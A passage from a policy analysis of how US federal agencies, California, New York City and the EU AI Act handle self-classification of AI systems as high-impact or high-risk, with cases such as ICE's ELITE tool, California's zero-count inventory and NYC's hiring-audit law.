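One of the 49 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since June 2025. It extracts addresses from warrants and criminal records to produce leads for officers who arrest people for deportation. DHS reasoned in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data", that officers check them before acting, and that enforcement decisions depend on the full investigation. Hendrix cites a report by the news site 404 Media, which obtained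 the user guide. According to that report, ELITE shows potential targets on a map, gives each address a confidence score, and lets agents pick neighborhoods to raid based on how much data they contain. If officers choose a neighborhood that way, the map influences their choice even if they check each address afterwards.

Homeland Security also kept its border surveillance towers out of the high-impact category. The towers' software detects people, vehicles and animals, and alerts agents when it classifies something as a person. The department reasoned that the AI "merely alerts" to something it was trained to detect. Froude (2026) replies in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents can dismiss a false alert after looking at the image, but nobody checks the images for people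 the software missed.

The disagreement is partly about the word "a" in OMB's test, which is whether an output is "a" principal basis. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that an important factor is enough, even if it is not the main one. On that reading, the towers almost certainly meet the test and ELITE probably does.

Homeland Security read the test narrowly even before OMB's 2025 memo loosened the presumption, so the memo cannot fully explain the department's classifications. In its 2024 inventory, the department ruled that a border detection system did not affect rights because an agent reviewed the output. Just Security found that the department had at first presumed that every immigration use affected rights, then withdrew that judgment for many of them. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* puts the share of uses in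 the top categories at 33% before these changes and about 20% after.

### Changes of status around the April deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3, 2026 deadline for OMB's minimum practices (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

In its April update, the Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact AI uses as not high-impact, which ended the review requirements for them. Both were Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: the Copilot office assistant and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own assistants. The department did not respond to a request for comment. The timing looks convenient, but the laboratory may have been correcting an overcautious entry, since a general office assistant was an odd thing to call high-impact.

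The Environmental Protection Agency similarly moved a records management system out of the high-impact category. It kept one deployed system in that category, even though it had not yet met all the requirements for it. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) says this system helps choose which hazardous waste producers to inspect. If the agency had mainly wanted to avoid paperwork, it would presumably have reclassified the inspection system too.

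Veterans Affairs filled in its compliance answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to "pre-deployment" or retired them, and the requirements then no longer applied. The memo requires agencies to stop using systems that do not comply, so the rule worked as intended if staff stopped using these four, and the department broke it if they did not. The inventory does not show which happened, because it does not include a log of who used each system after April.

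In July 2026, Homeland Security posted an updated inventory that listed ICE's license plate reading tool, operational since September 2025, as a pilot again. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE gave no reason and deleted the tool's safeguard answers, all of which had been "in-progress". ICE may have cut the tool back to a trial small and short enough to qualify for the pilot exemption. But it made the change after the deadline and removed duties it had not finished, so this looks more like avoidance than anything Energy or Veterans Affairs did.

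ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, the Hurricane Score, had been in use since 2019 and rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while awaiting an immigration decision outside detention. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, explains that the model took into account how closely officers already monitored the person, so someone under strict supervision was more likely to get a high score, which could then justify stricter supervision. A competent review should catch this flaw, but ICE did not report whether any review had.

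### Deleted answers and missing reasons

In the July update, Customs and Border Protection also downgraded its "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" entry from high-impact to presumed high-impact but ruled not to be. It gave no reason and erased the risk management answers it had previously filled in. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the agency had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it".

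Reporters found the deletion by comparing the July file with the January version. The July file alone has no sign that the answers ever existed. A less troubling explanation for the deletion is that a clerk cleared fields that no longer applied. The missing reason is harder to excuse, because OMB's instructions required one for this kind of classification.

The department explained some other changes in the same update. It downgraded a visa database and wrote that the system was an advanced search function, not a principal basis for any decision. Because the department gave a reason, outsiders can dispute it, for example by pointing out that officers use the tool's facial recognition to look for fraud. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, moved a screening tool up to high-impact and described its safeguards. It also deleted the entry for a customer service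 assistant without comment.

In January, ICE publicly listed a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. It corrected the list in July to give a start date of June 2025, so officers had been using the tool for about a year before the list showed it was in use.

### Systems missing from the public list

Readers of the public inventory cannot question how an agency classified a system that the inventory omits. Just Futures Law and two other immigrant rights groups sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained internal records showing that ICE was operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024. The public inventory listed 23 at the time, as Mackler reports. The border agency's internal records from the same period listed about 75 systems, 62 of them active. Its public page now lists roughly 60, so the public count eventually caught up with the internal one.

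ICE may have lawfully omitted some of its 19 or so missing tools. Agencies can withhold sensitive law enforcement uses, and a tool adopted since the last yearly list would not have appeared yet. But the department's own inspector general also found 66 uses that were on an internal list but that the department had left out of its public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that ICE's facial recognition system was among them.

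A case at the Small Business Administration closely resembles the invented benefits agency's fraud-ranking system. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to find fraud in pandemic relief loans. It did not list the pilot. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. Managers told the auditors it was not, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

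Fraud detection is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the inspector general probably has the better argument. As a pilot, though, the system might have qualified for an exemption if the agency had listed and certified it. The agency had no procedure for identifying high-impact uses, had never convened its AI governance board, and had published its first inventory only in March. These gaps suggest general disorganization more than a plan to hide one system. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

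### Why agencies hardly used waivers

An agency that could not meet a requirement in time could ask its chief AI officer for a waiver, but FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories. One of the few waivers in use covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department waived the tool's independent review even though it classified the tool as not high-impact, which meant the review was not required.

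Agencies probably rebut the presumption that their AI is high-impact, rather than seek a waiver, mainly because a waiver is more burdensome. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, while a rebuttal can in practice be two sentences long. An agency that applies for a waiver also concedes that its system is high-impact.

There are also more innocent reasons not to seek a waiver. Veterans Affairs did not need waivers for the 90 uses that it brought into compliance. Other agencies missed the deadline with no reported penalty, and if agencies can be late without consequence, they have little need for a waiver. Homeland Security, for example, posted its answers about three months late, after a partial government shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days by early April.

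Homeland Security has since given itself a broader waiver power. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, its chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes Bowman's objection that the officer needs no independent review, need not notify Congress or the public, and can leave a waiver in place indefinitely. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to OMB's requirements, but the extra safeguards the department set for itself have less protection from being waived.

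### The personnel office's memo on hiring

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that most common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. OMB presumes that hiring uses are high-impact, so Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, had to explain why the presumption would usually not hold. He argues that an official who independently reviews the supporting material, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's result has supplied a separate justification for the decision, so the AI's output informed the decision but was not a principal basis for it.

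| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements, requirements and interview questions | An official independently reviews, revises and adopts the draft | Officials adopt drafts without a substantive, documented review |
| Screening, summarizing and scoring applicants | An official checks the output against the whole application and justifies the result from it | Officials just approve the output, or cannot trace how the AI reached a score |
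| Checking a file before the final job offer | The AI finds missing paperwork, and staff verify any flag that could remove a candidate | The output influences a candidate's ranking, rating or eligibility |
| Studying completed hiring | The results describe overall patterns | Someone reuses the results in a decision about one person, which needs its own assessment |

The memo sets a stricter standard than the explanations in many inventories. Kupor writes that human oversight alone does not exempt a system, and that a system is high-impact if officials merely ratify its output. The memo applies only to hiring, but if Homeland Security had to meet the same standard for ELITE, it would need records of officers reaching their own conclusions from the source documents, not just a general assurance that they "review and validate" the output.

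Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but rejected the conclusion about evaluating applicants. He argues in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will greatly affect who gets the job, yet agencies need not test it or monitor it for harm. Froude objects more fundamentally to relying on human review, arguing that people cannot unsee an AI's answer. The software has already selected what to show them and what to leave out, so they may believe they are judging independently when they are not.

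The time AI is supposed to save is also a problem for Kupor's argument. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs 15 minutes to read each application, or 100 hours in total. An official who reads them all has made an independent judgment, but the AI has saved little time. If the official reads only the 40 that the AI ranks highest, the work takes 10 hours, but the AI has in effect rejected the other 360 people. This second arrangement should count as high-impact under the memo, and it is the one a busy office would be tempted to adopt. AI could still save some time without replacing the official's judgment, for example by pointing out the relevant lines of a résumé.

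Agencies could test whether the review is independent by having some officials decide a random sample of applications without seeing the AI's output, while others decide the same applications with it. If the two groups' results differed noticeably, the output would be influencing decisions. The memo suggests some sampling for accuracy but does not require this comparison. The agency's own staff also write the record that is supposed to prove independence.

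The personnel office has been open about its motive. Starr writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any AI in hiring as high-impact, and that the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80. But officials do not always gain by avoiding review. Starr also describes an incentive to overclassify, because the employee who tries a new tool is blamed if it goes wrong, while other people get the benefit.

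ICE had classified its own résumé tool as high-impact in January 2026. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates, and ICE was already using it while its testing and impact assessment were unfinished, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé screener, possibly the same one, sent recruits to offices without training. ICE retired its tool before the memo came out.

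### What auditors checked

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. A separate GAO review found that Homeland Security did not verify whether its entries were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses it listed was not. An agency gains nothing by wrongly listing ordinary software, so these mistakes suggest confusion. However, they were made before the high-impact category existed, when a mistaken listing had much smaller consequences.

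In February 2026 GAO found that Homeland Security's new inventory contained the required information. EconoTimes points out that the finding covered only whether the information was present, not whether any system was accurate or what effects it had. Hendrix reported that more than 80% of the risk management fields in the same inventory appeared to be empty. Most of those blanks are consistent with GAO's finding, because 183 of the 238 uses (77%) were not classified as high-impact, so the department did not have to complete those fields for them. GAO's finding did not address whether the classifications were right.

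Even when an agency answers a question about its AI system, the answer can be uninformative. ICE agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs of their faces. ICE had used the app since May 2025 and classified it as high-impact, but had not finished an impact assessment by January 2026. In the later update, when asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE wrote that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". It gave no results or error rate, and wrote that it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which the border agency operates. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the public cannot judge the risks of particular systems from entries like this.

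### Evidence of motive

None of these reports includes a message in which an official says they classified a system to avoid review. Reporters can establish what an agency changed and when, but they can only ask why, and HHS, Energy and Homeland Security did not reply. Their silence is weak evidence that they meant to avoid review, since agencies ignore reporters for many reasons. The coverage also concentrates on immigration enforcement, where public concern is greatest, so these cases do not show how often other agencies misclassify their systems.

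Auditors can question managers directly, which is how the dispute over the loan fraud pilot became known. But the managers gave a legal conclusion and did not say whether they had wanted to avoid the extra work.

Lawsuits for records can produce better evidence of what officials knew and why they decided as they did. The internal list proves that someone at ICE knew about tools missing from the public inventory, though the staff who compiled the inventory may not have known. Drafts and emails would be more informative, especially those from 2024, when Homeland Security withdrew its presumption that all immigration AI affects rights. Just Futures Law is now suing for records about other ICE systems, including ELITE. If those records include drafts of ELITE's classification, they could show whether officials studied how officers use the tool before ruling it low-impact, or decided first and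 looked for a reason afterward.

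## State and city checks: what was reported and what outsiders found

California requires state agencies to report their high-risk automated systems. New York City requires employers to publish audits of hiring software and the police to publish a policy for their surveillance technologies. Under each law, the reporting party first decides whether a system is covered, and others later checked some of those decisions. Only the hiring law requires an independent test of the system, so the other two are more disclosure laws than review laws. They still show how well self-reporting works when a definition determines what must be reported.

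### California's first count

California's AB 302, adopted in October 2023, required the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies were using, buying, developing or proposing. The department must report to the legislature each year until 2029. The list must describe the decisions each system supports, the data it uses, the alternatives to it, and any measures against errors or discrimination. The law doesn't require agencies to take such measures, and it sets no penalty for inaccurate reporting.

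The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) defines an automated decision system as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that produces a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. Someone must use that output to "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking", and the system must materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators and databases. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including those about access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

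California's test is easier to meet than the federal one, because an output only has to "assist" a decision rather than be a principal basis for it. The hypothetical benefits agency could hardly argue that its ranking of claims didn't help investigators choose which ones to open.

California's first survey of high-risk automated decision systems found none. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records replies from 198 of 204 agencies. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told the news site CalMatters that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that his department reported only what they told it. Even when the department has an agency's contract, he said, "we don't know how or if they're using it". The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* for agencies gives worked examples of high-risk systems but refers anyone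 who needs help interpreting the law to their own lawyers.

The count of zero was almost certainly wrong. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, the corrections department had for at least a decade used COMPAS, a scoring tool based partly on interviews with prisoners. Prison officials had reported using software to predict behavior after release, so they were not hiding it. They may have thought that a tool for planning rehabilitation had no "legal or similarly significant effect", although the law names criminal justice.

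The case against the employment department is less certain. Over the 2020 holidays it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters scored claims for fraud, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying that details could help criminals, so reporters could not establish that the department's "no" was false.

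Legislative staff had estimated that a separate bill, which would have required risk assessments of algorithms behind "consequential decisions", would cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An unnamed person familiar with the estimates told CalMatters that the estimates and the count of zero could not both be true. Porat suggested the estimates might have included systems that agencies were only considering.

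### California's second count

In June 2026 the state reported six high-risk systems in use. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists:

- COMPAS, which helps prison staff plan each person's rehabilitation;
- the California Static Risk Assessment, which predicts from age, gender and criminal record whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release;
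- a parole system that recommends penalties for violations and whether to end supervision;
- Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in online exams at California State University;
- Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays, also at the university;
- a Thomson Reuters system that sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk.

Some of these systems do more than advise. A prisoner with the highest score on the Static Risk Assessment cannot join certain community reentry programs and is labeled "High Control" for parole supervision. The corrections department says it can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

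The department of technology also interviewed agencies this time. It drew four questions from the wording of the law:

1. Has the agency enabled or used the system's automated decision features?
2. Does the system materially affect people, legally or in a similarly significant way?
3. Which areas of life does it affect?
4. Does it produce a simplified output for immediate decisions, or a more complex output that feeds into a fuller review before anyone decides?

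If officials applied the fourth question strictly, they could exclude systems the law covers, because a score that feeds into a long review still "assists" the decision. They apparently did not do this with the fraud system. The employment department described the system's output as one of many factors and said a human reviewed all of it, but still reported the system as high-risk. A federal agency could have used the same facts to argue that the output was not a principal basis for the decision.

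Each agency made the final decision about its own systems. Six agencies withdrew seven systems that they had first reported as high-risk, and the technology department agreed with every withdrawal. Most of the published reasons are convincing. Two of the systems informed general transport research, one was a cybersecurity monitor, and one analysed legislative bills. The California Science Center had listed a security camera system whose automated features were switched off, and a health agency had listed a funding portal that used no AI or statistical modelling to determine eligibility.

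The Department of Rehabilitation gave the weakest explanation. It withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", saying the system used only compilations of data, which the law excludes. That may be right, but the name suggests some modelling, and the agency did not describe what staff do with the results.

These withdrawals are good evidence of honest confusion, because the agencies had given themselves unnecessary work and then corrected the mistake. In 2025, agencies instead erred by answering "no" when they should have answered "yes", but they had little to gain from this beyond avoiding a form and some publicity. Neither survey establishes why the corrections department changed its answer.

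KPBS reports that the technology department attributed the higher count to checking responses more thoroughly, including by meeting with agencies. That can be only part of the explanation, because the department says it interviewed agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those interviews could remove systems from the list but were unlikely to add any. The department did let agencies submit late reports, which could add systems. About 165 of the 175 agencies that answered the survey never reported a high-risk system, and the department describes no interviews with them.

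AB 302 doesn't require reports from the University of California, the legislature, the courts or most state boards, though it covers the parole board and many professional licensing boards. CalMatters points out that it also omits local governments, whose police use AI, and school districts, whose teachers grade papers with it. The state's workers' compensation insurer declined to take part, citing a statute that exempts it from that chapter of law.

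The 2026 list also omits the state's general AI assistant, Poppy, and the university's version of ChatGPT. These omissions may be correct, because a tool for drafting documents does not normally score people, but an employee could ask either one to rank job applicants. The governor had ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, which might show whether employees do this. The technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

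### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen applicants or choose whom to promote must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favors people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

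The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules interpret that phrase to cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgment.

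Suppose an employer bases a hiring decision 40% on a software score, 30% on a résumé review and 30% on an interview. The employer needs an audit. If it lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it no longer needs one, even though the software is identical and the score will still decide many close cases. The employer sets and describes the weights itself, and outsiders rarely see the weights or the description.

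*Null Compliance* (2024) tested which audits and notices a job applicant could find. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about any audits or notices the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

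| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The data don't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. Where the students found no posting, the employer may not use such software, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it keeps private or has posted somewhere hard to find. Or it may send notices by email, which the students could not have seen because they did not apply for jobs.

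The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that complied, but they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many the law covered. The 14 audits would mean that 35% had complied with the audit rule if 40 of the 267 employers with local openings used covered tools, but only 7% if 200 did.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of those may use no software, and others may have carefully weighted a score to stay outside the definition. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs in order to comply. Leaving the law's scope by dropping the tools is better than doing so by describing them differently, though human recruiters may be no less biased than the software.

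Several employers posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. Under the city's rules, that is not enough to put a tool out of scope, because its score can still be the heaviest of several factors. This misreading spares employers an audit. One employer erred in the other direction, or was at least being cautious, by posting an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

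The published results look suspiciously good. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not post the audit. One employer in the researchers' pilot data had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool.

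Withholding the audit of a covered tool is non-compliance, but outsiders can't distinguish it from having no covered tool. The law also gives employers a reason to withhold a poor result, which does not violate Local Law 144 because the law sets no minimum ratio, but which could help somebody sue for discrimination if published. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year. An employer that thought it had a 1% chance of being caught would therefore expect to pay about $5,500 on average, which a company worried about a lawsuit might readily accept.

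The researchers would base the law's coverage on a tool's purpose, so that it included any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Outsiders could check a tool's purpose much more easily than its weight in a decision. But the researchers acknowledge that the change would remove one incentive to rely less on software. Some employers would also have to audit tools that barely affect their decisions.

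The sample leans toward professional jobs, and the students searched only a few months after enforcement began. More employers may have posted audits since then.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

New York State's Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that auditors made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software never reached the department.

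Complaints would be a poor way to find violations even with a working hotline, because an applicant would have to know that an employer had used a tool and had given it enough weight to require an audit. The *Null Compliance* researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

The department had also reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They reported that city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Employers might be able to explain some of the potential problems, but the difference is too large to come from a few borderline judgments. It suggests that an employer with a defective audit ran little risk of being caught.

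The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Interviews and demonstrations help most in deciding whether a tool is in scope, because an investigator who watches a recruiter work can see whether the score decides which candidates advance.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine has said he wants to enforce existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As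 AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. With better enforcement, the department would be more likely to catch employers that hide a covered audit, but it still couldn't act against an employer that has lawfully given its software slightly less weight than an interview.

### The police robot under a camera policy

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires New York's police department to publish "impact and use policies" for its surveillance technologies. According to the NYPD's *POST Act* page, the policies describe what a technology can do and the rules for using it. The Act also directs the department's inspector general to audit compliance every year (New York City Department of Investigation, *DOI’s Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report Assessing*, 2022).

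The dispute is over what counts as one technology. The police had grouped cameras from different companies, with different capabilities, under a single policy for "situational awareness cameras". In the first audit, the inspector general called this "contrary to the intent of the POST Act", which in his office's view requires a policy for each technology. City & State (2023) reports that the office warned the police could avoid writing a policy for a new tool by placing it in an existing group. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* reports that the same audit found the police had "largely complied" with the Act.

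The police treated a new system as part of an old one. This is the reverse of piecemeal deployment, but it can have a similar effect because nobody writes a policy about the new system as a whole.

The second audit, published in May 2024, examined that concern for five technologies introduced in 2023. One was Digidog, a remotely operated four-legged robot that carries cameras but, unlike a fixed camera, can walk into someone's home. The police had placed it under the camera policy. The inspector general's office found that this was an "overly expansive" grouping that undermined the Act's goals (City & State, 2024).

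The other four tools included the K5 patrol robot and StarChase, which attaches GPS trackers to vehicles. The police had added supplements to existing policies to cover these four. OIG-NYPD, the inspector general's office, accepted that approach because the tools were enhancements or new uses of technology the police already had, but it asked for changes to the supplements. The office therefore objected to the grouping of one tool in five and agreed that grouping is sometimes reasonable. A new document for every minor upgrade, such as a slightly better camera, would be of little benefit to a city.

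The police accepted five of the seven recommendations from the inspector general's office and rejected two. Jocelyn Strauber, who heads the city's Department of Investigation, identified the rejected recommendations in testimony summarized in citymeetings.nyc's *Recommendations from DOI's 2023 report on NYPD surveillance technologies* (2025). One would have added ways to track how officers use each technology, and the other would have required each policy to identify the technology's potential effects on protected groups. The Act does not require either measure. By accepting the other five, the police agreed to write a separate policy for Digidog and to group only technologies that are similar in capability and use.

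A separate policy can still leave things out. The third audit, in December 2024, covered drones, which already had their own policy. amNewYork reports that the policy did not fully disclose what the drones could do, including mapping, communications and breaking glass. These findings do not establish why the police grouped Digidog with cameras. They may have wanted to avoid attention to a controversial robot, or they may have followed a reading of the Act they had used since the beginning. The 2022 audit did, however, warn them about this kind of grouping.

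### Where each check began

| Law | What the check changed | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| AB 302 | Six agencies withdrew seven systems and published their reasons | Systems at agencies that answered "none" |
| Local Law 144 | State auditors found at least 17 potential problems where the city had found one | Employers that had posted no audit |
| POST Act | The police agreed to a separate policy for Digidog and limits on grouping | Safeguards that the Act does not require |

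The California interviews and the Comptroller's review of posted audits both began with systems that had already been declared. Such checks can correct a declaration but usually miss undeclared systems. The Cornell students began with a list of employers, so they found those that had declared nothing, but they had no power to make them explain why. The inspector general had the strongest position, because the office could start from the devices the police had introduced and had a legal duty to audit the department.

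California could get closer to that position without interviewing every agency. If about a tenth of the 165 agencies that reported nothing were wrong, interviewing 30 of the 165 at random would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Contracts would also show officials which agencies to ask, though Porat is right that a contract doesn't prove use. For the prison tools, officials could have started with state regulations, which require the corrections department to use risk and needs assessments.

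New York City has a similar gap in its records of its own AI. A state audit found that the city still relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use (City & State, August 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Without an independent list for comparison, it is unclear whether agencies are reporting more fully or just using more AI.

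## The EU AI Act: exemptions from the high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must assess and reduce the risks, document how the system works and show that it meets the Act's requirements. As in California and New York City, the party that would bear the duties first decides whether the law covers its system. But the Act also has a closed list of grounds for exempting a system that would otherwise count as high-risk.

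The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use these exemptions. The evidence so far is the text of the law, draft official guidance, and studies in which people classified sample systems.

### What falls outside the high-risk list

A provider can first argue that its software is not an AI system. The Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The requirement to infer excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A spreadsheet that gives applicants two points for a degree and one for each year of experience would probably fall outside the Act, even if it rejected the same people as a trained model would.

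Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes AI developed solely for scientific research, and testing before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. These exclusions apply however risky the system is. The Act excludes national security because the EU treaties leave it to each member state, and it excludes research so that developers can experiment before they have a product to assess. If a police force starts using a military surveillance system against ordinary crime, the use is no longer exclusively military and the Act applies.

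The remaining systems can be high-risk by either of two routes. One covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The other is a list of uses, Annex III, in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
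- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give many examples of uses that do and do not count. For instance, software that tracks a suspect by matching his face against a database performs biometric identification, which is on the list, but software that finds his car by its number plate does not.

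Classification also depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider might therefore try to escape the list by writing in its terms of service that customers must not use the product for hiring. The European Commission considers a bare disclaimer insufficient if the provider's advertising or examples promote the high-risk use anyway. It would also treat a general-purpose product as high-risk if the provider's documents do not consistently rule out such uses. (The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models underneath these products.)

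An employer that uses a general-purpose AI assistant to rank job applicants, against the provider's clear instructions, changes the assistant's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Many small employers presumably don't know this.

Adding a human reviewer does not take a use off the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having it does not exempt them. US agencies, by contrast, relied heavily on human review when they decided that address-finding software and border towers were not high-impact.

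### The four conditions for release

Article 6(3) releases a system on the Annex III list if its provider intends it to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve the result of work a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished document;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
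- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions.

The exemption does not apply to AI in regulated products.

Legislators assumed that a system meeting one of these conditions would not materially influence a decision and so would pose no significant risk. The provider does not have to show separately that the system is safe. The European Commission accepts that some risk may remain, but tells providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and to keep checking whether the system affects the outcome.

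A tool that does a simple task can still cause harm. Software that only extracts data from CVs could record an applicant with a foreign degree as having no degree, and a recruiter searching for graduates would never see that applicant. The US tool for recording details about migrant children's parents raised the same problem.

A system on the list that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as work performance, health, reliability or likely behavior. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule can also apply when the person profiled is not the job applicant. A tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistency could qualify for exemption under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters'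 personal characteristics.

### One CV tool, described two ways

Suppose a company sells software that sorts CVs and advertises it as "preparing applications for human review". The Act's list of high-risk uses includes analysing and filtering job applications, so the company must meet one of the four conditions to be exempt. It claims that the software performs a preparatory task.

In the first version, the software extracts each applicant's education, skills and previous jobs and puts them in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission considers an almost identical example exempt because the function is limited and does not materially affect who is selected. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Officials should correct this mismatch because providers have to state which condition they rely on.

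The company then adds a score from 0 to 100 for how well each CV fits the job, and shows the highest scores first. Recruiters can still open any CV, and the advertisement stays the same. This version is high-risk for two reasons. The score is a specific evaluation of an applicant, which is more than preparation because it influences the decision that follows. Predicting how well a person would do a job is also profiling, so no other condition could exempt the software either.

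| What the software does | Likely result under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converts file formats or puts degrees into standard categories | Exempt | It gives no applicant more weight than another |
| Organises CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It does not materially affect selection |
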